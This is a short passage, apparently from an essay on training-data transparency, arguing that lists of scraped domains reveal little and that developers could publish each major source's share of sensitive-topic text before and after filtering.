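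Disclosure changes nothing by itself, and Ball and Hackemann point out that it cannot restrain a developer beyond the law's reach or a state that does the censoring. A list of scraped domains also does not show how much of each site survived filtering, or which sites dominate a topic. To reveal a likely substitution effect, developers would have to publish each major source's share of the text on sensitive topics before and after filtering. The basic counts should be quick to produce, since OpenAI counted its keywords across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.
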